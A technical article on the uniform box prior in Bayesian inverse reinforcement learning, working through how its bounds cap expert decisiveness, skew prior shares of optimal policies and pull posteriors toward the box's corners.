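# Uniform box priors over rewards in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and their boundary effects

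## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and its box-shaped prior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm is given demonstrations by an expert, such as a human driver, and must find the reward function that the expert was pursuing. Sometimes researchers want to know the reward function itself, as in models of animal learning or of a poker opponent. Often they want it so that a machine can do the expert's job, possibly in surroundings where the expert never worked.

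Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combining a prior distribution over rewards with a model of how an expert chooses actions. For a user with no information about the reward, they proposed drawing each state's reward independently and uniformly between -R_max and R_max, where R_max is the largest absolute reward the prior allows. This is called the box prior because the permitted rewards fill a square with two states, a cube with three, and a hypercube with n, each with sides of length 2R_max. The boundaries of the box influence the result in ways that the demonstrations do not control, even though the prior looks neutral.

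### Decision processes and Q*

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s, a, s') for landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1, and a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t.

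Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state. They reasoned that demonstrations usually carry little information about the value of particular actions, so a richer reward function would risk overfitting. A reward function is then a list of n numbers, one per state. Many later authors assign a reward to each state-action pair, so n is the number of states times the number of actions.

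A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value at a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards that an agent collects by starting there and following the policy. The optimal policy has the highest value at every state, and V* denotes its value. Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

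Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') max_a' Q*(s', a')

An example process has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "move", which always succeed. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the rewards are r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. An agent in state 2 should stay there, which gives V*(2) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An agent in state 1 should move, which gives V*(1) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The four values of Q* follow.

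| State | Q* of "stay" | Q* of "move" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 9.1 |

In both states, the better action's value is 0.9 higher than the other's. More generally, the agent can reach the better state on the next step from either state, so V*(1) and V*(2) differ only in the first reward, and V*(2) - V*(1) = r₂ - r₁. Moving to state 2 is therefore worth γ(r₂ - r₁) more than moving to state 1, from either state and for any two rewards.

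### One behaviour, many rewards

In the inverse problem, the learner knows everything about the process except R. The data are k observed state-action pairs, (s₁, a₁) to (s_k, a_k), and they rarely determine R uniquely. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a process of four states, s0 to s3, and two actions, in which the expert always takes a1. In s1, that action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each; all other state-action pairs have deterministic outcomes. A high reward at s1 would explain why the expert keeps returning there, but so would a high reward at s2 or s3, because a1 may lead from s1 to either state. They count at least three reasonable kinds of reward function and conclude that the answer has to be a probability distribution over reward functions.

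Some unreasonable rewards are also candidates. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so it is always consistent with an optimal expert. In the two-state process, an expert who moves from 1 to 2 and then stays is optimal whenever r₂ ≥ r₁, which holds in half of the square. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the term feasible set for all the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour under a given model of how the expert chooses. The set is unbounded for each of the three common models the paper studies.

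One approach picks a single member of the set by some further criterion. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name maximum margin and maximum entropy as the best-known criteria. The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidates and weights them. This preserves the uncertainty, which can then be used to choose a cautious policy or decide which demonstration to request next, but the weights need a justification.

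### The likelihood and Bayes' rule

The weights come from Bayes' rule. Write O for the observed pairs:

P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / P(O)

P(R) is the prior, P(O | R) is the likelihood, and the left-hand side is the posterior. To obtain a likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the expert. The expert is trying to maximize total reward, and so does not take random actions merely to explore. The expert's policy also stays the same over time, which lets them treat the k choices as independent given R and multiply their probabilities. For each single choice they make the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q* value. The result is the softmax likelihood:

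P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(α Q*(s, a'))

The 2007 paper uses the symbol Z for the sum and describes it as a "normalizing constant". The sum is the same for every action in a state, but it varies with the reward R because every Q* in it depends on R. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues write the sum out in full, which matters here because the cancellations described below happen only when the whole denominator is present.

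The rationality coefficient α sets how strongly the expert is assumed to prefer actions of higher value. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. As α grows, the expert approaches perfect optimality. With the rewards above, an expert in state 1 of the two-state process chooses "move" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-0.9α)), which is 0.71 for α = 1 and 0.99 for α = 5. Assuming a softmax expert also means that the all-zero reward no longer explains all behavior well. Under that reward the expert would choose at random, so repeated good choices are evidence against it.

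Ramachandran and Amir note that α is, strictly speaking, another unknown, but they fix it for simplicity. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still use this model as the standard description of the expert, in experiments ranging from small grids to Atari games played from raw pixels.

### The case for the box

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue for the prior in two steps. They first justify treating the rewards of different states as independent by appealing to maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the most spread-out distribution compatible with what one knows. If one knows nothing that links one state's reward to another's, the rewards under that distribution are independent and identically distributed.

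The second step is to choose that common distribution. For a user who is "completely agnostic", *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests the uniform distribution between -R_max and R_max. The maximum-entropy principle also supports this choice, since the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions on a bounded interval. The resulting density is (1/(2R_max))^n inside the box and zero outside. For problems with more structure, the paper also suggests a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior when a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

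The argument takes the bound as given, yet someone who knew nothing about the rewards would hardly know R_max. Ramachandran and Amir anticipate this and propose an improper flat prior, P(R) = 1 for every reward vector, for users who would rather not name a bound. "Improper" means that the prior does not integrate to one. Such priors are often harmless, because the data can make the posterior proper. Here they cannot, as the two-state process shows. Write d = r₂ - r₁ for the difference between the rewards and m = (r₁ + r₂)/2 for their average level. The likelihood depends on d alone, so

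∫∫ P(O | r₁, r₂) dr₁ dr₂ = ∫ P(O | d) dd × ∫ dm

and the last integral is infinite. No number of demonstrations repairs it. Lazzati and Metelli reject the constant prior on the same ground: the feasible set is unbounded, so an average over it diverges. Some restriction on the size of the rewards is therefore necessary for a posterior to exist at all, and in the box prior the walls do that job.

### Equivalent rewards

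The average level m drops out of the likelihood because of a general fact about decision processes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave optimal behaviour as it was. Their main answer is now known as potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for a transition from s to s' by

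R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, prove the result in a few lines. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expectation on the right, gives the Bellman equation for R', whose solution is Q*(s, a) - Φ(s). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The softmax probabilities do not change either, because the factor exp(-αΦ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels.

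A constant shift of the reward is the simplest case. Setting Φ(s) = -c/(1 - γ) in every state adds c to every reward and raises every Q* by c/(1 - γ). In the two-state process, adding 0.5 to both rewards raises all four entries of the table by 5 and leaves the lead at 0.9. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which actions are optimal, but it multiplies the differences between their Q* values by that number. Tripling the rewards in the example raises the lead to 2.7, and with α = 1 the probability of the better action rises from 0.71 to 0.94. Tripling α instead would have the same effect, because the likelihood depends on the scale of the rewards only through the product of α and R.

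An equivalence class is a set of rewards that produce the same behaviour in the given environment, and any member can be called its representative. The members of a class depend on the model of the expert. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the classes exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For a softmax expert, and rewards that do not depend on the state the agent lands in, the full policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. If the learner sees only trajectories, the rewards of transitions that the expert can never reach are also undetermined. For an optimal expert, the classes are much larger and include all positive rescalings of their members.

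Which potential functions are allowed also depends on the form of the reward function. The shaping term depends on the next state, so a reward that depends only on the current state can absorb it only for some choices of Φ. In the two-state process, each state can lead to either state, so Φ must take the same value at both, which leaves only constant shifts. Each class is then a line parallel to the diagonal in the plane of r₁ and r₂. At the other extreme, Skalse and colleagues note that a deterministic process with rewards on state-action pairs permits every potential function. Each class then has as many dimensions as there are states.

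The likelihood is constant within a class by definition, so only the prior distinguishes between the class's members. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general Bayesian result that, conditional on the part of a model that data can identify, the remaining part has the same distribution after the data as before. In the two-state process, d is the identified part and m is the remainder. The box requires both m - d/2 and m + d/2 to lie between -R_max and R_max, which confines m to the interval from -(R_max - |d|/2) to R_max - |d|/2. For a given d, the posterior for m is uniform over this interval, however many demonstrations there are.

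The interval, however, shrinks as the difference grows. With R_max = 1, if the expert's choices suggest d = 0.5, the level m can lie anywhere within 0.75 of zero. If they suggest d = 1.8, m must lie within 0.1 of zero, and the two rewards must be close to -1 and 1. The user seems to have learned the level of the rewards, although the demonstrations contained no information about it. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* describes this kind of indirect learning, in which the data inform one quantity and that quantity limits the range of the other, as common in partially identified models. Under the box prior, the limit comes entirely from where the bounds are set.

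The box prior raises three questions. As demonstrations accumulate, does posterior mass gather in the interior, on the faces (where one reward equals plus or minus R_max) or in the corners (where every reward does)? Within an equivalence class of rewards, which member does the box bias the posterior mean or the most probable reward towards? Ramachandran and Amir approximate the posterior with PolicyWalk, a sampler that steps between neighbouring points of a reward grid. How do the grid spacing and the walls of the box affect its samples?

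## What the uniform box assumes before any demonstration

### Why the rewards need a bound

In the two-state process, the flat prior P(R) = 1 fails because no demonstration bounds the average level of the rewards. If the expert is optimal, demonstrations don't bound the scale of the rewards either, since rescaling them leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the expert's behaviour in a single environment may not reveal which of two rewards is the true one.

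A softmax expert might seem to escape half of this problem, since the scale of the rewards affects how consistently the expert chooses. Whether the data then limit the scale depends on what the expert did. Take a process with one state and two actions, a and b, with rewards r_a and r_b. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their Q* values differ by d = r_a - r_b, and the expert chooses a with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(-αd)). Suppose the user fixes the average level by decree and puts a flat prior on d alone. If the expert chose a on k_a occasions and b on k_b occasions, substituting p for d gives

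∫ p^(k_a) (1 - p)^(k_b) dd = (1/α) ∫₀¹ p^(k_a - 1) (1 - p)^(k_b - 1) dp

The right-hand side is finite if the expert chose each action at least once. If the expert always chose a, it is infinite, because the likelihood rises toward one as d grows. Good experts often choose the same action every time, so the infinite case is common.

Statisticians call such data separated. In logistic regression, separation sends the maximum-likelihood estimates to infinity, and *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) warns that an improper prior may produce an improper posterior. *Modelling Heterogeneity Using Bayesian Structured Sparsity* (2021) restates a theorem from Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009) that a multinomial logit model, the standard softmax model of choice, has a proper posterior under a constant prior if and only if a finite maximum-likelihood estimate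 exists. The theorem does not carry over directly to every decision process because Q* is not linear in the rewards, but it does cover the one-state case once the level is fixed.

Users who avoid priors also need to bound the reward. They might choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the value lost by not following the best policy for the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which this criterion cannot rank policies. An expert takes action a₁ in the starting state, and the learner must act in a new environment where the actions have different effects. One feasible reward gives zero to all three actions in the starting state and K to everything else. If that is the true reward, a learner who always takes a₁ in the new environment loses γK/(1 - γ). Under a second feasible reward, a learner who always takes a₂ loses K/(1 - γ), and learners who mix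 their actions also lose in proportion to K. Nothing limits K, so every policy has infinite worst-case regret.

Inside the box, every policy's value lies between -R_max/(1 - γ) and R_max/(1 - γ), which limits regret to 2R_max/(1 - γ). For an optimal expert, the size of the box does not affect the choice of policy, because multiplying R_max by ten multiplies every feasible reward in the box, and therefore every regret, by ten. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) restricts rewards to the interval from 0 to 1, which is the box with R_max = 1/2 shifted by a constant.

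### R_max as a claim about the expert

With a softmax expert, the size of the box matters. We can write the reward as R = R_max u, where every entry of u lies between -1 and 1. The prior on u is uniform for any R_max. The likelihood depends on α and the scale of the rewards only through their product, so the posterior for u depends on R_max only through αR_max. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends the uniform prior when only the range of the reward function is known. But rewards have no natural unit, and their range affects behaviour only in combination with α. For a given α, choosing the range limits how decisive the expert can be.

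The one-state process shows this limit exactly. The difference d cannot exceed 2R_max, so the expert cannot choose the better action with a probability above

1 / (1 + exp(-2αR_max))

With two actions, the highest probability with which the expert can choose either one is 0.73 for αR_max = 0.5, 0.88 for αR_max = 1 and 0.998 for αR_max = 3. If the expert chooses action a on 95 occasions out of 100 and the user has set αR_max = 1, no reward in the box reproduces that frequency. To allow a probability p, the user needs αR_max to be at least ½ ln(p/(1 - p)), which is 2.3 for p = 0.99. The cap falls as the number of actions rises. With A actions, it is 1/(1 + (A - 1) exp(-2αR_max)), reached when one action has reward R_max and all the others have -R_max. For αR_max = 1, the cap is 0.71 with four actions and 0.45 with ten.

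In longer problems the cap can be much looser, because small rewards add up over time. Suppose the rewards depend only on the state, and one action leads permanently to a state with reward R_max while the other leads permanently to a state with reward -R_max. The two actions' Q* values differ by 2γR_max/(1 - γ), or 18R_max for γ = 0.9. With αR_max = 1, the expert then makes the wrong choice about once in 66 million times. In the two-state process of "stay" and "move", where a wrong choice affects the reward for only one step, the better action has a probability of at most 0.86 under the same settings. Using α = 1 and R_max = 1 in different processes can therefore impose a tight cap in one and a very loose cap in another.

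If α stays the same, a smaller R_max makes the modelled expert choose more nearly at random, which changes the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir remark that a small R_max is not really a restriction, since one can multiply the posterior mean by a constant afterwards without changing its optimal policy. They are right about the multiplication, but the posterior has already changed by then.

### How large a difference the box expects

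The cap describes the most extreme reward in the box. To see what a typical reward implies, one needs the distribution of the difference between two entries. Fix a difference d = r_a - r_b. Both r_b and r_b + d must lie between -R_max and R_max, which leaves r_b an interval of length 2R_max - |d|. The joint density of the two rewards is 1/(2R_max)² throughout the square, so the density of d is

f(d) = (2R_max - |d|) / (4R_max²) for |d| ≤ 2R_max

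The graph is a triangle with its peak at d = 0. Two independent uniform rewards are therefore more likely to be close together than far apart. Integrating the density from x outwards on both sides gives

P(|d| > x) = (1 - x/(2R_max))²

The two rewards differ by less than 0.59R_max in half of all pairs, and by more than 1.5R_max in only one pair in sixteen. Preferences depend on these differences, so a user who is "completely agnostic" about each reward still assumes that strong preferences are rare. The softmax formula turns that assumption into a prediction of how the expert will behave in the one-state process.

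| αR_max | Highest possible probability of the better action | Median probability under the prior | Share of the box where it is at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.85 | 26% |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.997 | 73% |

At αR_max = 0.5 the user expects an expert who does little better than tossing a coin, and at αR_max = 10 one who hardly ever errs. No row represents broad uncertainty about the expert's consistency, which would require a prior on α as well.

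### Why most of the box lies near a face

A single entry lies within a fraction ε of a face, meaning that its absolute value exceeds (1 - ε)R_max, with probability ε. The entries are independent, so all n of them avoid these outer strips with probability (1 - ε)^n. The share of the box in which at least one entry lies in a strip is

1 - (1 - ε)^n

For ε = 0.05, the chance that at least one entry lies near a limit is 5% with one entry, 40% with ten and 99.4% with a hundred. Almost every reward drawn from a hundred-dimensional box is therefore close to some face. Each entry still has only a 5% chance of being near a limit, so on average five of the hundred are. A sample with a few entries near the limits is therefore no sign that the demonstrations pushed them there.

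The large share near the faces matters mainly for the extreme rewards. The largest absolute entry averages nR_max/(n + 1), and the span, the largest entry minus the smallest, averages 2R_max(n - 1)/(n + 1). With a hundred entries, those averages are 0.99R_max and 1.96R_max, and the probability that the span is less than R_max, half its maximum, is 101/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-29. With many states, R_max is therefore a confident estimate of the largest absolute reward in the process rather than a loose upper bound. Doubling R_max to be safe in effect assumes that the extreme rewards are twice as large.

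Sparse rewards have almost no prior probability for the same reason. Suppose that at least 90 of 100 states have rewards within a tenth of R_max of zero, as in a task with a few goals and a few hazards. Each reward falls in that range with probability 0.1, so the binomial formula gives a probability of about 6 × 10^-78 that at least 90 do. Demonstrations can outweigh such a low prior probability only if they give separate evidence about most of the rewards.

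### The prior over optimal policies

A prior over rewards implies a prior over behaviour. If one draws rewards uniformly from the box and computes an optimal policy for each, every policy appears in proportion to the volume of the region of the box where it is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli argue that a truly uninformative prior would make all deterministic policies equally likely, and prove by example that the box prior does not.

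Their process has two states, two actions and a separate reward r_ij for taking action a_j in state s_i. In s₁, action a₁ stays and action a₂ leads to s₂. In s₂, both actions stay, so there is no way back. With R_max = 1, the box has four dimensions and a volume of 2⁴ = 16. The policy that takes a₁ in both states is optimal when

r₁₁ ≥ (1 - γ)r₁₂ + γr₂₁ and r₂₁ ≥ r₂₂

Lazzati and Metelli let γ approach 1, which reduces the conditions to r₁₁ ≥ r₂₁ ≥ r₂₂. The entry r₁₂ is then free and contributes a factor of 2. The volume is

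2 ∫₋₁¹ ∫_{r₂₂}¹ (1 - r₂₁) dr₂₁ dr₂₂ = 2 ∫₋₁¹ ½(1 - r₂₂)² dr₂₂ = 2 × 4/3 = 8/3

That is one sixth of the box. There are four deterministic policies, so equal shares would be one quarter.

Counting also gives the share of one sixth, without an integral. Three independent draws have six equally likely orders, and only one of them is r₁₁ > r₂₁ > r₂₂. Staying in s₁ and taking a₂ in s₂ also requires a single order, r₁₁ > r₂₂ > r₂₁, so its share is also one sixth. Leaving for s₂ and taking a₁ there requires only that r₂₁ be the largest, which happens in two of the six orders. Leaving and taking a₂ requires only that r₂₂ be the largest, so each of these two policies has a share of one third.

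A short calculation extends this to any discount factor. Shift and rescale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which does not change the optimal policy. Staying in s₁ is optimal if r₁₁ exceeds X = (1 - γ)r₁₂ + γ max(r₂₁, r₂₂). A uniform draw exceeds a given number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1 - x, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so

P(stay) = 1 - E[X] = 1 - (1 - γ)/2 - 2γ/3 = 1/2 - γ/6

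The two actions in s₂ are interchangeable and split each case evenly.

| Policy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in s₁; a₁ in s₂ | 0.25 | 0.175 | 1/6 |
| Stay in s₁; a₂ in s₂ | 0.25 | 0.175 | 1/6 |
| Leave s₁; a₁ in s₂ | 0.25 | 0.325 | 1/3 |
| Leave s₁; a₂ in s₂ | 0.25 | 0.325 | 1/3 |

Leaving does better because it gives the agent a choice between two rewards later, and the better of two draws tends to beat a single draw. The more the agent cares about the future, the more that choice is worth. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version for rewards on states. Suppose one action (the wider) leaves the agent a copy of every option that another action (the narrower) would leave, and perhaps more. For any reward that favours the narrower action, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favours the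 wider action. The wider action is therefore optimal for at least half of these rearrangements. Rearranging the states leaves the box unchanged, so under the box prior the wider action is at least as likely to be optimal as the narrower one.

The effect can be very large, as in Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, where "game over" is a state the player never leaves. Suppose a player maximizes average reward and can reach N states where it can stay forever, including "game over". Heading straight for "game over" can be optimal only if its reward is the highest of the N, which has probability 1/N under the box prior. When N is large, someone using this prior is therefore almost certain, before seeing any play, that an expert would avoid the ghosts.

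When rewards depend only on the state, as in the 2007 paper, some policies are optimal only on a set of rewards with zero volume. Lazzati and Metelli show this with a process that has two states and the actions "stay" and "move". Always moving and always staying are each optimal only if r₁ = r₂, which is a diagonal line with no area in the square of possible rewards. The other two policies, which go to one of the states and remain there, are each optimal on half of the square. This result is not specific to the box, since any prior with a density gives zero probability to a line. The four policies would be optimal equally often only under a prior that put all its mass on r₁ = r₂, which would mean the expert has no preferences.

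The unevenness between deterministic policies disappears when averaged over environments. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, all deterministic policies have the same expected volume. Their proof pairs each environment with another in which the effects of two given policies' actions are swapped. In the example above, the partner is a process in which a₁ leaves s₁ and a₂ stays there. The policy that takes a₁ everywhere has a share of one sixth in the first process and one third in the second, which average to one quarter. The result holds because the names of actions are arbitrary. It is of little use when the transition probabilities are known, as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes, and it fails for softmax experts, whose stochastic policies correspond to slices of different lengths.

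### Whether equal weight per policy is the right standard

Lazzati and Metelli object to the box because, they argue, unequal weights on policies amount to prior knowledge that the user does not have. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead starts with a prior over policies, updates it on the demonstrations and then derives a distribution over rewards from an assumption about how close to optimal the policy is. But whether weights are equal depends on what one counts. In the process without a way back, an expert who starts in s₁ can do three distinguishable things: stay forever, leave and repeat a₁, or leave and repeat a₂. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the box gives each of these a probability of one third. Equal weight per policy gives them one half, one quarter and one quarter, because it counts "stay" twice, once for each action the policy could prescribe in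 a state that the expert never enters. Judged by observable behaviour from s₁, the equal weighting of policies is therefore the biased one.

A deeper objection is that having a goal ought to affect behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare policies that are optimal for randomly drawn rewards with policies drawn uniformly at random. They generated 10,000 deterministic processes with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, in which every state had an action that stayed put. They solved half of the processes, assigned random policies in the other half and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed put in some state, which policies rated as more goal-directed did less often. Xu and Rivera define a policy's goal-directedness as its probability when rewards are drawn at random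 and solved, divided by its probability when policies are drawn uniformly. In the example with shares of one sixth and one third, this ratio is 2/3 for the policies that stay and 4/3 for those that leave. A reward prior that gave every policy equal weight would make the ratio 1 for every policy, so no behaviour would be evidence of a goal, even though inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert has one.

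This does not justify giving every reward equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that their "most" counts all rearrangements of a reward function equally, although some are more likely to be specified in practice, and that designers usually try to write good reward functions. Switching to another independent prior would not remove the unevenness either. The argument from the six orders does not use the uniform distribution, so a Gaussian or Laplace prior gives the same figure of one sixth as γ approaches 1. The tilt towards open options comes from treating the rewards as independent and identically distributed, whereas the cap on decisiveness and the near-certainty about the span depend on the box itself.

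How much the policy shares matter also depends on what the expert has shown. If the expert is optimal and the demonstrations include its action in every state, Bayes' rule divides by the volume of the remaining region, so it makes no difference whether that region filled a sixth of the box or a third. Only the distribution of rewards inside the region affects later decisions. The shares matter when the demonstrations omit some states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an observer has watched an optimal expert only in s₂, where the expert took a₁. Those demonstrations provide no information about whether r₁₁ is high or low, yet the box prior predicts that the same expert would leave s₁ with probability 0.65.

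## Where the posterior settles as demonstrations accumulate

The one-state process with actions a and b is small enough to follow the posterior exactly as demonstrations arrive. Under the box prior, the difference d = r_a - r_b has the triangular density proportional to 2R_max - |d|. Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(-x)), so that a softmax expert chooses a with probability σ(αd). If the k observations contain k_a choices of a and k_b choices of b, Bayes' rule gives

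p(d | O) ∝ (2R_max - |d|) × σ(αd)^(k_a) × (1 - σ(αd))^(k_b)

The same formula applies to the two-state process with "stay" and "move" if αγ replaces α, because the better action's value is higher by γ times the difference in rewards. The results below are calculated directly from this formula and its extensions.

### An expert who always makes the same choice

If the expert chose a every time, the likelihood is σ(αd)^k. Once αd exceeds about 2, this is close to exp(-k exp(-αd)), which is nearly zero for small d and nearly one for large d. It reaches 0.37 at d = ln(k)/α, and most of its rise occurs over an interval of length about 4/α. If αR_max is large and k is moderate, both lengths are tiny compared with 2R_max. The likelihood then approximates a step function at zero, which rules out d < 0 and weights all positive differences equally.

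The posterior in that case is the prior cut to d > 0, with density (2R_max - d)/(2R_max²). Its mean is

∫₀^(2R_max) d (2R_max - d)/(2R_max²) dd = 2R_max/3

The user has learned only that r_a is larger than r_b, so r_a has mean R_max/3 and r_b has mean -R_max/3, the averages of the larger and smaller of two uniform draws. The average of the two rewards is still distributed symmetrically around zero, and both means are far from the boundaries of the box.

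Further demonstrations of the same choice move the step to the right only logarithmically, from 2.3/α after ten demonstrations to 6.9/α after a thousand. The table gives the posterior mean of r_a as a share of R_max, computed by numerically integrating the formula. The posterior mean of r_b is the negative of this value.

| αR_max | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
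| 3 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

In the bottom row the posterior hardly moves from one third. In the top row it runs into the corner where r_a = R_max and r_b = -R_max. To see how fast, let x = 2R_max - d be the gap between d and its largest possible value. Near the corner the prior density is proportional to x. The log-likelihood falls by about kg for each unit of x, where

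g = α / (1 + exp(2αR_max))

is the slope contributed by one observation. The posterior density of the gap is therefore proportional to x exp(-kgx). This is a Gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 2/(kg).

With R_max = 1, α = 1 and k = 100, the slope g is 0.119 and the formula gives a mean gap of 0.17. The exact value is 0.14, a little smaller because the log-likelihood steepens as d moves away from the corner. With α = 3, the slope is only 0.0074 and the formula gives 2.7, which is larger than the range of positive differences. The formula does not apply here because the posterior has not yet concentrated in the corner. Exact integration gives a mean gap of 0.44. The likelihood is close to zero for small differences but varies little among large ones. Its value at the corner is not quite double its value at d = 1.6.

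The less rational expert drives the rewards closer to their limits because the box puts a lower cap on the probability that this expert chooses the better action. With αR_max = 1, even the most extreme reward in the box gives the better action a probability of 0.88, so a hundred identical choices in a row have a probability of about three in a million. Every other reward in the box makes them even less likely. With αR_max = 3, the same choices have a probability of 0.78 at the corner, and many less extreme rewards explain them almost as well. A posterior concentrated tightly in the corner is therefore a sign that the expert was more consistent than the box allows.

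The number of demonstrations needed to reach the corner grows exponentially with αR_max. The formula gives a mean gap of a tenth of R_max when k is about 170 for αR_max = 1, about 2,700 for αR_max = 3, and nearly a billion for αR_max = 10. When αR_max is 10 or more, no realistic data set is large enough for the posterior to reach the corner.

Once the posterior begins to approach the boundary, its speed follows from a general theorem. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior in an ordinary model becomes Gaussian as data accumulate, its width shrinks like 1/√k, and the prior stops mattering. This result assumes that the true parameter lies in the interior of the allowed set. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (Bochkina and Green, 2012) covers the case where it lies on the boundary. The motivating problem is a medical scan that reconstructs the concentration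 of a radioactive tracer, which may be exactly zero in parts of the body. If the log-likelihood still slopes towards the boundary at the best-fitting point, the parameter's distance from the boundary shrinks like 1/k instead of 1/√k. This distance follows an exponential distribution if the prior density is flat at the boundary, and a Gamma distribution if the density goes to zero or infinity there as a power of the distance.

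In the two-action posterior, the distances R_max - r_a and r_b + R_max become independent exponential variables with mean 1/(kg), because the box prior is flat in each reward separately. The prior for d vanishes linearly at its endpoint, so the gap between d and that endpoint is a Gamma variable with shape 2. These descriptions agree because the gap is the sum of the two distances, and the sum of two such exponentials has exactly that Gamma distribution.

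More data also does not remove the effect of the prior's shape at a boundary. In Bochkina and Green's example of n Poisson counts that are all zero, the 95% credible interval for the rate θ runs from 0 to 1.92/n if the prior density grows like 1/√θ near zero, but only to 0.27/n if it grows almost as fast as 1/θ. The same applies to rewards as demonstrations accumulate. If the prior density grew like the inverse square root of the distance to R_max, the average distance of r_a from R_max would be half what it is under the uniform prior at every large k.

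### An expert who sometimes chooses differently

Now let the expert choose a in a fraction f of the observations, with f strictly between zero and one. The likelihood peaks where the predicted probability equals the observed fraction, at

d = (1/α) ln(f/(1 - f))

provided that this value lies within 2R_max of zero. The posterior then behaves in the ordinary way. Its width is about 1/(α√(k f(1 - f))) and the triangular prior shifts it by an amount that shrinks like 1/k.

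With α = 1, R_max = 1 and an expert who chose a in 80 of 100 observations, the likelihood for the reward difference peaks at ln 4 = 1.39. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.25, and the prior lowers the peak by about 0.1. With 10,000 observations in the same proportion, the standard deviation is 0.025 and the shift is 0.001. As observations accumulate in this proportion, the posterior concentrates at the difference that reproduces the expert's behaviour, and the effect of the box's boundaries disappears.

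The walls of the box still limit the individual rewards. With d at 1.39, the average of the two rewards is uniform within 0.31 of zero, so r_a is uniform between 0.39 and 1, and r_b is uniform between -1 and -0.39. Many samples of r_a would fall close to the wall at 1, but the density there is the same as in the rest of the slice.

Whether the expert mixes actions enough to keep the posterior away from the corner depends on the cap, σ(2αR_max). For αR_max = 1, the cap is about 0.881. An expert who chose a in 95 of 100 observations exceeds it, so the posterior still concentrates at the corner, but more slowly. The slope per observation is α(f - σ(2αR_max)), where f is the fraction of observations in which the expert chose a. With α = 1, the slope is 0.069, compared with 0.119 for an expert who always chose a. If f equals the cap, the slope is zero and the gap shrinks only like 1/√k.

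A single departure from always choosing a can change where the posterior settles. Suppose the expert chose b once in 100 observations and keeps to that proportion. With α = 3 and R_max = 1, the required difference is ln(99)/3 = 1.53, which fits in the box, so the posterior settles in the interior of the range for d. If the expert had chosen a every time, the posterior would eventually have gone to the corner. With α = 1, the required difference is 4.6, which does not fit in the box, so the one departure makes little difference.

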